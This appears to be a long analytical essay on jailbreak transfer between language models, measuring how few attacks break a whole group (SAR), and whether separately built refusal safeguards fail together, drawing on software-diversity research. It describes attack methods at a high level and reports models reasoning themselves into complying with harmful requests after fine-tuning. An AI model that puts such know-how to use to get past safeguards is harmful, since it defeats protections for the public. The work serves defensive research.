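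Models from one developer can differ considerably in how vulnerable they are to the same kind of attack, even though they presumably share much of their training. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports results for the same kinds of attack on three Anthropic models. A simple attempt at persuasion succeeded 0.42% of the time on Claude Fable 5, 3.00% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on Claude Fable 5.1. The success rate of a more elaborate method, which adapted to the model's answers, varied less, from 5.02% to 8.75%. The researchers created new attacks for each model, so the study did not test whether a jailbreak found on one model works on the others.

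### Telling shared weaknesses from strong attacks

Attacks that break the most resistant models may transfer well simply because they are strong, and this can look like a shared weakness. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that someone has 50 strong attacks and 50 weak ones. Model A fails against 80% of the strong attacks and 20% of the weak ones, and model B against 40% of the strong and 10% of the weak. Suppose also that, among attacks of the same strength, those that break A are no more likely than the others to break B. B still fails against 34% of the attacks that break A and only 16% of the rest, because more of the attacks that break A are strong.

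B then fails against 25 of the 100 attacks. A fails against 50, of which 40 are strong and 10 are weak. B should fail against 16 of those 40 strong attacks and 1 of the 10 weak ones, which is 34% of the attacks that broke A. An attack that has broken A is therefore more likely than average to break B, even though the models share no particular weakness. If the real figure were 60%, the strength of the attacks alone would not explain it, and the models would probably share some weaknesses.

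If jailbreaks transfer mainly because some attacks are strong enough to break almost any model, making every model harder to break would do more good than forcing models to differ.

Two research groups could also test the same jailbreaks on the same models and disagree about whether they transferred, because they measured success differently. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three open models. One attack, which translated requests into languages with little training data, succeeded 96.0% of the time when they searched the answers for particular words, but 2.7% of the time when another model judged whether the answers were actually harmful and useful. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two other attacks.

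Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their competition, and a few rule changes would make it a much better test of shared weaknesses. Each contestant would attack only one model, so that nobody could carry an attack from one model to another. The contest would include ordinary harmful requests as well as hidden instructions. The organisers would then send every successful attack the same number of times to every model, including the one it first broke, and judge all the answers with one carefully checked method. They would publish the results for each pair of models in both directions, alongside the transfer expected from the strength of the attacks alone.

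They would also need to test the models with and without the developers' filters. A developer could look for the cause of any remaining transfer by training several versions of one model that differed only in how they learned to refuse. If jailbreaks transferred much less between these versions than between versions with the same refusal training, varying refusal training would be a useful defence. If they transferred just as well, Angell and colleagues would probably be right that the weakness comes from how the models represent text.

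## How many attacks does it take to break a whole group of models?

Transfer tests compare models two at a time, so they don't show how many different jailbreaks an attacker would need to break a whole group. The success rate on each model doesn't show this either. The table gives a made-up example with two groups of three models (A, B and C) and four attacks on each group.

| | Attack 1 breaks | Attack 2 breaks | Attack 3 breaks | Attack 4 breaks |
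|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First group** | A, B and C | A | B | C |
| **Second group** | A and B | A and C | B and C | None |

In both groups, two of the four attacks break each model, so the success rate on every model is 50%. Transfer is also the same, because half of the attacks that break any one model also break any other. But attack 1 alone breaks every model in the first group, whereas breaking every model in the second takes two attacks.

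### Systemic adversarial robustness

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues proposed a measure that separates these two groups. Systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) is the smallest number of distinct attacks that breaks a chosen share of a group of models, divided by the size of the group:

**SAR = k / M**

where *M* is the number of models and *k* is the smallest number of attacks that together break enough of them.

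In an example group of five models, attack A breaks models 1, 2 and 3, attack B breaks models 3 and 4, and attack C breaks only model 5. Breaking 60% of the group, or three models, takes only A, so SAR is 1/5. Breaking 80% takes A and either B or C, so SAR is 2/5. Breaking every model takes all three attacks, so SAR is 3/5. SAR at full coverage would be 1/5 if one attack broke all five models, and 1 if each model needed its own attack.

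An attack here is a complete input for one harmful request. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues calculate SAR for each request separately and then average the results. A low SAR therefore means that a few wordings work on most of the models for a typical request, not that one wording gets every kind of harmful answer.

SAR also counts only shared attacks, so a shared procedure could break every model in an afternoon without lowering it at all.

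### Finding the fewest attacks

Computing SAR is a version of the set-cover problem, a well-known problem in computer science. One example is finding the fewest fire stations that can reach every district of a city. In SAR, the attacks correspond to the stations and the models to the districts.

No known method solves every large case quickly, so people often use a greedy method. At each step, they choose the attack that breaks the most models not yet broken, and they stop when they have broken enough. This can use more attacks than necessary. Suppose one attack breaks models 1, 2, 3 and 4, another breaks 1, 2 and 5, and a third breaks 3, 4 and 6. The greedy method starts with the first attack because it breaks four models, then needs both of the others to break all six, even though the second and third would have been enough.

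With only six or eight models, the greedy shortcut probably matters less than the lack of a complete list of attacks. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues have to search for each attack. They look for one input that breaks as many models as possible, remove the broken models, and search again for an input that works on the rest. They proved that, if it is possible to break enough of the models at all,

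**true number ≤ estimated number ≤ (1 + ln τ / α) × true number**

where *τ* is the number of models to break and *α* measures how good the search is. An *α* of 1 means that every search finds the best attack there is, and an *α* of 0.5 means that it finds one that breaks at least half as many of the remaining models as the best would. To break six models, a perfect search could overestimate the number of attacks by a factor of at most 2.8. With an *α* of 0.5, the limit rises to 4.6. Nobody can measure *α* without knowing the best possible attack, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues treat the formula as a guide and not as a guarantee.

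The estimate can be too high but not too low, so a poor search makes a group look more varied than it is. A search might find three inputs when a better one would find a single input that breaks the same models. This also complicates comparisons of a group before and after training. If the search works better on the newly trained models, the estimate will fall even if the true number has stayed the same.

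### Groups of image classifiers

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested the measure on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, where they could control how much the models differed. They trained three groups of 20 networks:

| Variety | What differed between the 20 networks |
|---|---|
| Low | Only the random numbers each network started from |
| Medium | Also the sample of training images, the distortions applied to them, and other details of training |
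| High | Also the design of the network |

Each attack in this experiment was an image of a digit with slightly altered pixels, and a network counted as broken if it misread the digit. The search looked for one image that fooled all the remaining networks. Two groups could have very different SARs even when their networks were about equally robust individually. Fine-tuning the networks on a common teacher could also lower SAR without changing their individual robustness much.

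This is the clearest evidence in the paper that a shared teacher can give models shared weaknesses, because a general loss of robustness doesn't explain it. But a digit classifier only chooses among ten answers and has nothing that corresponds to refusal, so language models need to be tested separately.

### Language models before and after distillation

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested two groups of language models. One had five Qwen models and a Llama model, and the other had eight models from five developers, including OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. They compared each group in its original form with versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and then with versions trained further on reasoning text attributed to Claude Opus. In the main experiment, they searched for suffixes that would make the models comply with 100 harmful requests. The table shows the average number of attacks per request,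 which is the reported SAR multiplied by the size of the group.

| Group | Models to break | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | All 6 | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| | 5 | 2.31 | 2.18 | 1.25 |
| | 3 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Eight models | All 8 | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| | 6 | 3.50 | 2.42 | 2.23 |
| | 4 | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

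The number of attacks needed to break a whole group fell after each round of training, but the larger drop came in a different round for each group. In the group of six, training on DeepSeek-R1's text reduced the number by about 6%, and further training on Claude's text reduced it by another 44%. In the group of eight, the first round reduced it by 25% and the second by another 6%. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues concluded that neither teacher was consistently worse.

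The original models were fairly easy to break together even before distillation. Breaking three of the six took 1.22 attacks on average, so a single suffix must have been enough for most requests. Most of the later decline in attacks needed came from the models that were hardest to break.

A third experiment followed ten small models, with 135 million to 5 billion weights, as they were trained on text from DeepSeek-R1. By the end, SAR (apparently at 85% coverage) had fallen by 15.0%, while individual robustness, the share of attacks that a model resists, had fallen by 5.3%. SAR also fell sooner, dropping significantly after the models had seen 5% of the training text, compared with 15% for individual robustness. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues take this as evidence that SAR gives earlier warning of danger to the whole group. A developer who tested only its own model might have noticed little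 change.

### More alike, or just weaker?

SAR can fall because the models have come to share more weaknesses or because each has become easier to break. Only the first makes a group more of a monoculture, and the comparison between 15.0% and 5.3% doesn't distinguish between the two.

Suppose that each of ten models resists 90% of attacks, and that knowing which attacks break one model doesn't help predict which break another. Someone trying attacks at random would need about 28 on average to break all ten. If every model's robustness then falls to 85%, a relative drop of 5.6%, but the models become no more alike, the average falls by about a third, to about 19. SAR counts well-chosen attacks instead of random ones, so the figures would differ, but a measure of the whole group can easily fall faster than individual robustness without the models becoming more similar.

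Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add to the problem by setting SAR to 1 for any request where the search never breaks enough models, as though every model had needed its own attack. Suppose that in a group of six models, at least one resists every attack on 30 of 100 requests, and the other 70 requests take two attacks each. The average is (30 × 6 + 70 × 2) / 100 = 3.2 attacks per request. If training weakens the resistant model so that only 10 requests remain out of reach, and the other 90 take two attacks each, the average falls to 2.4, and the group appears a quarter less robust because one model got worse.

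They also count a model as broken if it gives a harmful answer to the plain request, without any attack. This is a sensible way to describe what an attacker faces, but it means SAR falls when training makes a model refuse less, even if no jailbreak works on more models than before.

Researchers studying other kinds of shared failure have dealt with this by comparing the observed result with what chance would produce. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined commercial services for recognising speech, emotions in faces, and the sentiment of a text. On one collection of spoken commands, three companies' services failed on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of the recordings. If they had failed independently, all three would have failed on

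**0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472 ≈ 0.027**

or 2.7% of the recordings. They actually all failed on 12.9%. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes dividing the observed rate by the expected one, which here gives nearly 5. If the services had merely become less accurate, with no greater tendency to fail on the same recordings, both rates would have risen and the ratio would not have.

SAR has no such correction, but researchers could add one. They could keep each model's success rates, randomly shuffle which attacks break it, and recalculate SAR. If the real SAR fell much further than the shuffled SAR after distillation, the models would probably have become more alike in what breaks them. Some of the overlap might still come from attacks strong enough to break almost any model.

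Toups and colleagues also found that individual services improved while doing little about the failures they shared, which is a good reason to measure groups as well as single models. When one company's service improved, on average only 10% of the improvement was on inputs that both of its competitors got wrong, although such inputs made up 27% of those it could have improved on. These were classifiers from 2020 to 2022 making ordinary mistakes, not models under attack, but developers who each repair their own model's refusals could similarly leave shared weaknesses in place.

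### Fine-tuning without a common teacher

Even if much of the fall occurred because each model was individually weakened, the common teacher might have caused that weakening, or almost any further training might have done the same. There is a good deal of evidence that fine-tuning weakens refusal even when the training material is harmless. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes this to damage to the internal mechanism that leads a model from a harmful request to a refusal.

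*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) found a particularly large effect in models trained to reason about mathematics, science or code. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests. Afterwards they did so for between 60% and 95%, without any jailbreak. The reasoning of many of these models included justifications for complying, such as the assumption that a request about stealing credit card details came from a security professional. As few as 1,000 training examples could produce this behaviour. It also appeared in models trained only by reinforcement learning, without a teacher model's answers to copy.

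The comparison with SAR isn't exact, because Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran their main tests with the models' written reasoning switched off, which left less opportunity for reasoning to lead the models to comply. But when Yong and Bach looked inside one of their models, they found it was already more inclined to comply at the end of the user's request, before it had written any reasoning. They also found that adding as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training brought refusal back above 95%. If the decline in SAR has the same cause, developers might be able to prevent much of it without changing teachers.

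Evidence from DeepSeek's distilled models is mixed. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compares six models before and after distillation, using risky questions in Chinese. Refusals and responsible answers generally declined. Harmful answers became less common in some models but more common in the Qwen models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. If all six models had inherited the same weakness from the teacher, the results should have been more uniform.

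To separate the effect of a common teacher from the effect of training itself, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues would have needed a control group of the same models after a similar amount of training without a common teacher. Their appendix doesn't include one, but it repeats the comparison with other ways of searching for attacks, including one that rewrites each request in ordinary language, and SAR generally falls in those tests too. This makes it less likely that the result depends on one kind of attack, but every version compares untrained parents with trained descendants. In the test with rewritten requests, they also chose the requests for parents and descendants separately, 25 for one group and 22 for the other.

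As a simple control, researchers could train three copies of the group of eight on answers to the same questions. In the first copy, all the models would learn from one teacher. In the second, each would learn from a different teacher, and in the third, each would learn from its own earlier answers. If SAR fell about equally in all three, the shared teacher would not be the cause.

The order of the teachers causes a similar difficulty because both groups learned from DeepSeek-R1 first and Claude Opus second. The second drop could be due to Claude's text, the combination of the two, or just more training. No experiment reversed the order. The appendix reports a test of the group of eight after training on Claude's text alone, but that test used the method that rewrites requests, so its result can't be compared directly with the figures in the table.

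The group of six is also weaker evidence than the group of eight, whose models had already been trained to follow instructions or to reason. The appendix lists six DeepSeek parents that match the smaller group's description and classes them as base models without safety alignment, which have little refusal to lose. When asked for something harmful, a base model may ramble or add more questions instead of answering, and a judge would count that as safe. Training it to answer questions properly would then make it look easier to break, even though no refusal mechanism had changed.

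### How a teacher might pass on a weakness

The common teacher may still matter. In Angell and colleagues' distillation test, students trained on harmless answers became better stand-ins for their teacher. This suggests that several students of one teacher might also become more like one another, even without copying any harmful answers.

Other experiments suggest that only some traits pass easily from teacher to student. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (October 2026) reports that students trained on text written by their teachers could pick up some of the teachers' behaviour on standard tests, even when the text was just lists of numbers. But when a teacher had a hidden trigger that made it refuse, its students inherited little of this behaviour. They inherited considerably more when they learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next word, which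 are usually available only to people who can run the teacher themselves. A general readiness to comply might therefore spread through copied text more easily than a weakness to one particular jailbreak.

Hidden signals in the text are an even less likely explanation when teacher and student come from different developers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes tests of ten traits, such as a fondness for an animal or a particular emotion, that can pass to a student through unrelated text. The signals worked less reliably when a different model had written the text, apparently because they depend on features peculiar to one model. Claude would have had to pass such signals to models built by several other companies. A student built on any model can still copy the visible features of a teacher's answers, such as their tone and the habit of starting to help straight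 away.

Shared ancestry is another source of common weaknesses. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models inherit vulnerabilities from the pretrained model they came from. This may help explain why a single attack so often broke half of the six-model group, which included five Qwen models. It doesn't explain why SAR fell after distillation, because distillation didn't change the models' ancestry.

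### The judge, the teacher's name and the models tested

The results also depend on the automatic judge that decided whether each answer was harmful. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of answers could raise a judge's miss rate on harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points. Distillation changes style, since students learn to write like their teacher. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to half of the attacks both before and after distillation, but the judge misses 34% of them in the old style and 10% in the new. The recorded success rate would rise from 33% to 45%. The judge could equally miss more harmful answers in the new style, which could hide a real decline in robustness.

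*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges also become unreliable when the attack or the model changes, sometimes doing little better than chance. Angell and colleagues found in their own work that weaker judges often counted an answer as a successful jailbreak because the model hadn't refused, even when the answer contained nothing harmful. This made transfer look more common than it was. People could check a sample of answers from before and after distillation to see whether this error affected SAR.

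Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also describe their tests inconsistently. They call the second teacher Claude Opus 4.6 in the main text and Claude Opus 4.5 in parts of the appendix. The results for their main attack method cover 100 requests from one collection, but the appendix lists 25 from another. These may be mistakes, or the appendix may describe separate experiments. Either way, readers can't reliably tell from the figures which version of Claude had which effect.

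All the models were open, and the groups were small. The main search also used each model's probabilities for the next word, which an attacker usually can't see in full when a company hosts the model. We therefore don't know whether the most capable commercial models have a low SAR. A rough estimate may not require new attacks, because Dziemian and colleagues already ran the same 2,679 attacks on all 13 models in their competition. Researchers could apply the greedy method to those records to look for a small set of attacks that breaks every model in a given scenario. The size of that set would be an upper limit on the true number.

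## Do separately built safeguards fail separately?

Software engineers faced this question in the 1970s, when some proposed N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately. A computer runs every version on the same input and uses the majority answer. Supporters expected the versions to fail independently, which would make joint failures very rare. By the mid-1980s, Airbus was using two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310 airliner, and Swedish railways were using pairs of programs for signals.

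### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately to the same specification fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar data, check 15 geometrical conditions, and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor.

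A program entered the experiment once it had passed 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new inputs. For each input, they compared a program's 241 results with those of a carefully checked reference program, and counted any discrepancy as a failure.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1 input in 100. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together:

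| Programs that failed on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that this would have happened on only about 127 inputs. To check that the difference wasn't luck, Knight and Leveson calculated

**z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))**

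where *K* is the number of joint failures, *n* is the number of inputs, and *P* is the probability that at least two independent programs fail on the same input. Independent programs would give a *z* above 2.33 only 1% of the time. The experiment gave 100.51.

Programs written in different places still failed together. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

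Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One program failed 231 times for this reason and another failed 37 times, each time on an input where the first also failed. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

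### The critics and the reply

The experiment angered some supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The reply gives one side of the dispute, but some of its answers rest on published data.

The critics said that the students had worked too casually and that 200 tests were too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had also run their own tests, and that their programs were more reliable than those from any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The critics also thought that a 6-page specification left little room for variety, and pointed to a UCLA study with a 64-page specification. Knight and Leveson answered that the longer document prescribed algorithms and data structures, which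 made the programs more alike.

The critics reported that identical faults were rare in the UCLA study. Knight and Leveson objected that programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, so counting identical faults doesn't test independence. Their best answer was a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of the critics. The group ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also found that the programs did not fail independently.

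Another objection was that two programs may fail on the same input but give different wrong answers, in which case a vote won't choose either. This objection matters much less for refusal, because a safeguard either stops a harmful request or lets it through, so two that both fail have made the same mistake.

Knight and Leveson's experiment showed some benefit from using separate versions, and they never claimed there was none. A single program failed on about 0.07% of inputs, while a majority vote of three failed on about 0.004%. Voting made failure roughly 17 times rarer, compared with several hundred times if the programs had failed independently.

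*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, varying the agents, models and programming languages. The programs again often failed together, but voting among three programs cut the average number of failures in a million tests from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had not blamed their specification. Developers who train models to refuse harmful requests have no precise specification of harm, and a request that is ambiguous under one company's policy is probably ambiguous under another's.

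### Why separate work leads to joint failures

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation in 1985, which Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, sets out clearly. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the difficulty of an input, meaning the share of all the programs people might write for the task that would fail on it. If two people work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on that input is θ × θ. Averaging over all inputs gives

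**P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)**

where *p* is the average failure rate and Var(θ), the variance, measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. Independence would give *p*² alone. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice separately written programs fail together more often than independent ones, even if their authors never met.

The same reasoning applies to safeguards and attacks. Suppose that 10% of attacks are hard to stop, with θ = 0.9, and the other 90% are easy, with θ = 0.01. One safeguard then misses

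**p = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.099**

or about 1 attack in 10. Two independent safeguards would both miss 0.099², or 0.0098, which is about 1 in 100. But the actual rate is

**E[θ²] = 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.01² ≈ 0.081**

or about 1 in 12. Of 1,000 attacks, the first safeguard misses 99, and 90 of these are hard ones. The second safeguard misses 81 of those 90. It has therefore stopped only 18 of the 99 attacks that reached it, although it stops 90% of attacks in general.

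Adding more safeguards of the same kind barely helps. With ten, about 3.5% of attacks (0.1 × 0.9¹⁰) would get past all of them. If the ten were independent and each had the same miss rate, about 1 in 10 billion attacks would get past them all.

In this model, a program that fails on an input always fails on it, but a language model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Littlewood's version for hardware uses the same formula and covers parts that sometimes fail and sometimes work.

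In this model, two developers who share no code, data or teachers would still build safeguards that fail together if some attacks are hard for everyone to block. This is why strong attacks can transfer between language models that share no particular weakness. Common training data or a common teacher could make joint failures more likely by making the same attacks hard for both developers to block.

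### A second method with different weaknesses

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to forced diversity. An input can then have one difficulty for method A and another for method B:

**P(both fail) = E[θ_A × θ_B] = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)**

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. A negative covariance makes joint failures rarer than they would be if the two methods failed independently. The table continues the example with a second safeguard that is as good on average as the first but weak against a different 10% of attacks.

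| Attacks | First safeguard misses | Second safeguard misses, if built the same way | Second safeguard misses, if built differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10% | 90% | 90% | 1% |
| Another 10% | 1% | 1% | 90% |
| Remaining 80% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| **All attacks** | **9.9%** | **9.9%** | **9.9%** |
| **Missed by both safeguards** | | **8.1%** | **0.19%** |

The two possible second safeguards look equally good when tested alone, but when paired with the first safeguard, one lets through about 43 times as many attacks as the other. Most of the benefit of a second safeguard depends on how few hard-to-catch attacks the two share. If half of the attacks that are hard for one to catch were also hard for the other, 4.1% of attacks would get past both. The pair does better than two safeguards that fail independently only if they share fewer hard attacks than chance would produce, here less than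 a tenth of each safeguard's hard attacks.

Littlewood thought a negative covariance unlikely in practice. But he also showed that, other things being equal, two versions built by the same method are the worst case, so using different methods can only help. The second method might be worse in general, but a moderately worse one can still be the better choice. For example, if the second safeguard missed 90% of a different 20% of attacks, it would miss 18.8% of all attacks on its own, nearly twice as many as the first, but the pair would miss only 0.28%.

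### Separation, forced diversity and tailored diversity

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, brought these models to computer security and distinguished three ways of trying to make safeguards fail at different times:

| Approach | What the designers do | Best result they can hope for | Possible equivalent for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Keep the safeguards from sharing causes of failure | Independence, though they shouldn't expect to reach it | Two companies train their models without copying each other |
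| Forced diversity | Build the safeguards by different methods | No joint failures in theory, but nobody can say in advance how much it will help | Two models learn to refuse by different kinds of training |
| Tailored diversity | Make each safeguard strong where they know the other is weak | No joint failures, though some attacks will probably still get through | A company trains a filter on jailbreaks that have beaten its model |

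AI developers currently have some separation, which is the weakest of these, and even that is incomplete because many of them train on similar data and some train on each other's outputs. Standards for checking software require the checker to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that two companies can meet these requirements and still use the same AI model, or models trained on the same public text.

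As a remedy, the paper proposes measuring the ratio of observed to expected joint failures for each pair, much as *Picking on the Same Person* did. In the example above, the ratio is about 8 for two safeguards built the same way and 0.2 for two built differently. The paper predicts that the suppliers' names will be a poor guide to this ratio, but nobody has yet tested this.

Separation also protects against only some threats. Littlewood and Strigini discussed the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find websites. Spreading the servers around the world protects them from floods and fires. If an attacker has to guess a different password for each, attacking all 13 takes 13 times the work. But if all the servers run software with the same hidden flaw, distance adds almost no protection. Jailbreaks are like attacks on a shared flaw, because sending the same text to a second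 company's chatbot takes very little effort.

Choosing safeguards that cover each other's weaknesses requires more detailed test results than developers usually publish. Littlewood and Strigini considered a company choosing two intrusion detectors, which are programs that watch a network for attacks. The two detectors with the best overall scores aren't necessarily the best pair, because they may miss the same attacks. The company needs to know how often each detector misses each type of attack.

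With these figures, the company can put a limit on joint failures even if it knows nothing about how the detectors interact. Both detectors can't miss an attack more often than the better of the two does, so the joint rate is at most the sum, over all types, of each type's share of attacks multiplied by the lower of the two miss rates. For the differently built safeguards in the table, the limit is

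**0.1 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.01**

or 1%. From the overall scores alone, the company could conclude only that the pair misses at most 9.9%.

### Can probability describe a deliberate attacker?

A common objection is that attacks aren't random. Someone who has beaten one safeguard is skilled and will look for a way past the next, so giving a probability that the second one fails may seem meaningless.

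Littlewood and Strigini replied that engineers had once said much the same about software. A faulty program fails every time it receives the wrong input, so its failures aren't random in the way a worn-out part's are. But nobody knows which faults remain or when the wrong input will arrive, and people use probability to reason about such uncertainty. An attacker is also uncertain about the system, and its owner is uncertain about what attackers will try and when. For events that happen only once, Littlewood and Strigini interpreted probability as strength of belief instead of long-run frequency.

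They did not expect accurate numbers. They thought statistics were of some use for vandalism by large crowds but almost none for a single attack by a hostile government. But even rough probabilities can show that one design is better than another over a wide range of assumptions, and experts have to state those assumptions, so others can challenge them. A company that calls its safeguards "sufficiently secure" has already made a judgement about probability.

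They also recognised that attackers learn. Once someone finds a hole, others may exploit it heavily until the owner repairs it, so a new break-in and its later repetitions are different problems. In the earlier example, suppose that attackers find out which 10% of attacks are hard and send only those. Two safeguards built the same way, each missing 90% of these attacks, then both miss 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of what they receive. This is exactly the rate that independence predicts, because every remaining attack is equally hard. A test using only those attacks would find no correlation between the safeguards, even though together they stop only 19% of the attacks.

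Two differently built safeguards would do far better. Someone who sent only attacks that are hard for the first safeguard to stop would get past both 0.9% of the time, and sending only those that are hard for the second would succeed no more often. To succeed more often, the attacker would need an attack that is hard for both to stop. The models cannot show whether one exists, because they describe the attacks that safeguards receive, not those a determined person might eventually invent.

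### Language models that make the same mistakes

Most measurements of joint failure in language models use exam-style questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. If the models picked wrong answers at random, they would agree on a third of these questions with four options and a ninth with ten. They agreed more often than that, even when they came from different companies.

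In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to each answer, adjusting for how often two accurate models agree because both are right. They found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They see this as a problem for plans to have one model check another's work, since the checker may overlook mistakes it would have made itself.

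In September 2026 Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked whether one can predict which models will fail together from their ordinary writing. They collected about 190,000 answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how different the models' texts were with a compression program. If two texts have many patterns in common, compressing them together saves a lot of space. Their distance is

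**(size together − smaller size alone) / larger size alone**

so two texts that compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and 150 bytes together are (150 − 100) / 120, or about 0.42, apart. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that they could explain by which characters each model used, leaving the part due to their order.

They compared the result with how often each of the 703 pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated sets of questions. After correction for chance, shared wrong answers were about half as common among the most different pairs as among the most similar (scores of 0.086 and 0.167, where 0 means no more agreement than chance). How much the models' answers differed in meaning, which researchers measure more often, made almost no difference to the score (0.139 and 0.141).

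This is useful because anyone can collect text from a closed model. But the relationship is weak. With the models' ability and the meaning of their answers held constant, the correlation between difference and shared failure averaged −0.22. It was negative on all ten sets of questions, but clearly so on only four. With the uncorrected distance, the correlation was slightly positive, so the result depends on the correction. Tieman and Markou didn't test whether combining the most different models makes a system more reliable.

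### How much agreement is too much?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that such measurements depend heavily on what the researchers expect independent models to do. Garg also worked on the 2025 study of correlated errors, and Raghavan on the 2021 theorem about monoculture in hiring.

If two models each answer 60% of questions correctly, and their results are independent, they will both be right on 36% of questions and both wrong on 16%, so they will agree on 52%. Now say half the questions are easy, and each model gets 90% of them right, while half are hard, and each gets 30% right. The models still average 60%, but if their results are still independent within each half, they agree on 82% of the easy questions and 58% of the hard ones, or 70% overall. A researcher who ignored difficulty would find far more agreement than expected, even though the models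 have no quirks in common. The extra agreement comes from the variance in difficulty, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

Jo and colleagues reanalysed two sets of results, one covering 72 models and 14,042 questions and the other 451 models and 11,994 questions. When they allowed for the difficulty of the questions, most of the excess agreement between models shrank greatly, and some became slightly negative. They also proved that a flexible enough account of the questions can explain away any amount of agreement.

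However, researchers have to estimate how hard each question is from the models' own results, and this can hide a real monoculture. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, those models seemed hardly correlated, because any question they all got wrong counted as hard. The correlation appeared once the comparison included other companies' models, which got some of those questions right. For the collection of 72 models, Jo and colleagues couldn't tell whether there was no monoculture or whether the models were too similar to reveal one. In the larger collection, models clustered by developer, and Jo and colleagues concluded that some monoculture was present.

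This criticism also applies, at least partly, to Tieman and Markou's figures. Their correction accounts for questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, but it appears to use each model's overall error rate, so some of the remaining agreement may come from questions that are hard for every model.

The reason two safeguards fail together matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If the attack exploits a quirk shared by the methods developers now use, a different method might stop it. If the attack is hard for every possible method to stop, developers would do better to limit what the model can do or who can use it. Tests on existing models can't fully separate these cases, because an attack that beats all of them may only exploit a quirk in how everyone builds models today.

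### Wrong answers are not failures of refusal

None of these studies measured refusal. A model that gets a chemistry question wrong lacks some knowledge or has reasoned badly, whereas a jailbroken model may answer it perfectly. Attackers also adapt to the models, which exam questions don't. Two models with the same misconceptions could still have had quite different refusal training. The studies make it less plausible that models from different companies are independent in general, but they don't measure how often two models will miss the same attack.

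A little evidence bears more directly on refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan's detectors of harmful requests had the same strong and weak categories. Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict this if some harmful requests are hard for any model to recognise.

A company that runs a model behind a filter could measure how often both fail on the same attack without seeing anyone else's weights. It would test the unfiltered model and the filter separately on the same attacks, and record which attacks of each type each one missed. If both missed the same role-play attacks much more often than their individual miss rates for role-play predict, the filter would be repeating the model's mistakes, and the company could use those attacks to train a better filter.

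## Does the attacker need one model or many?

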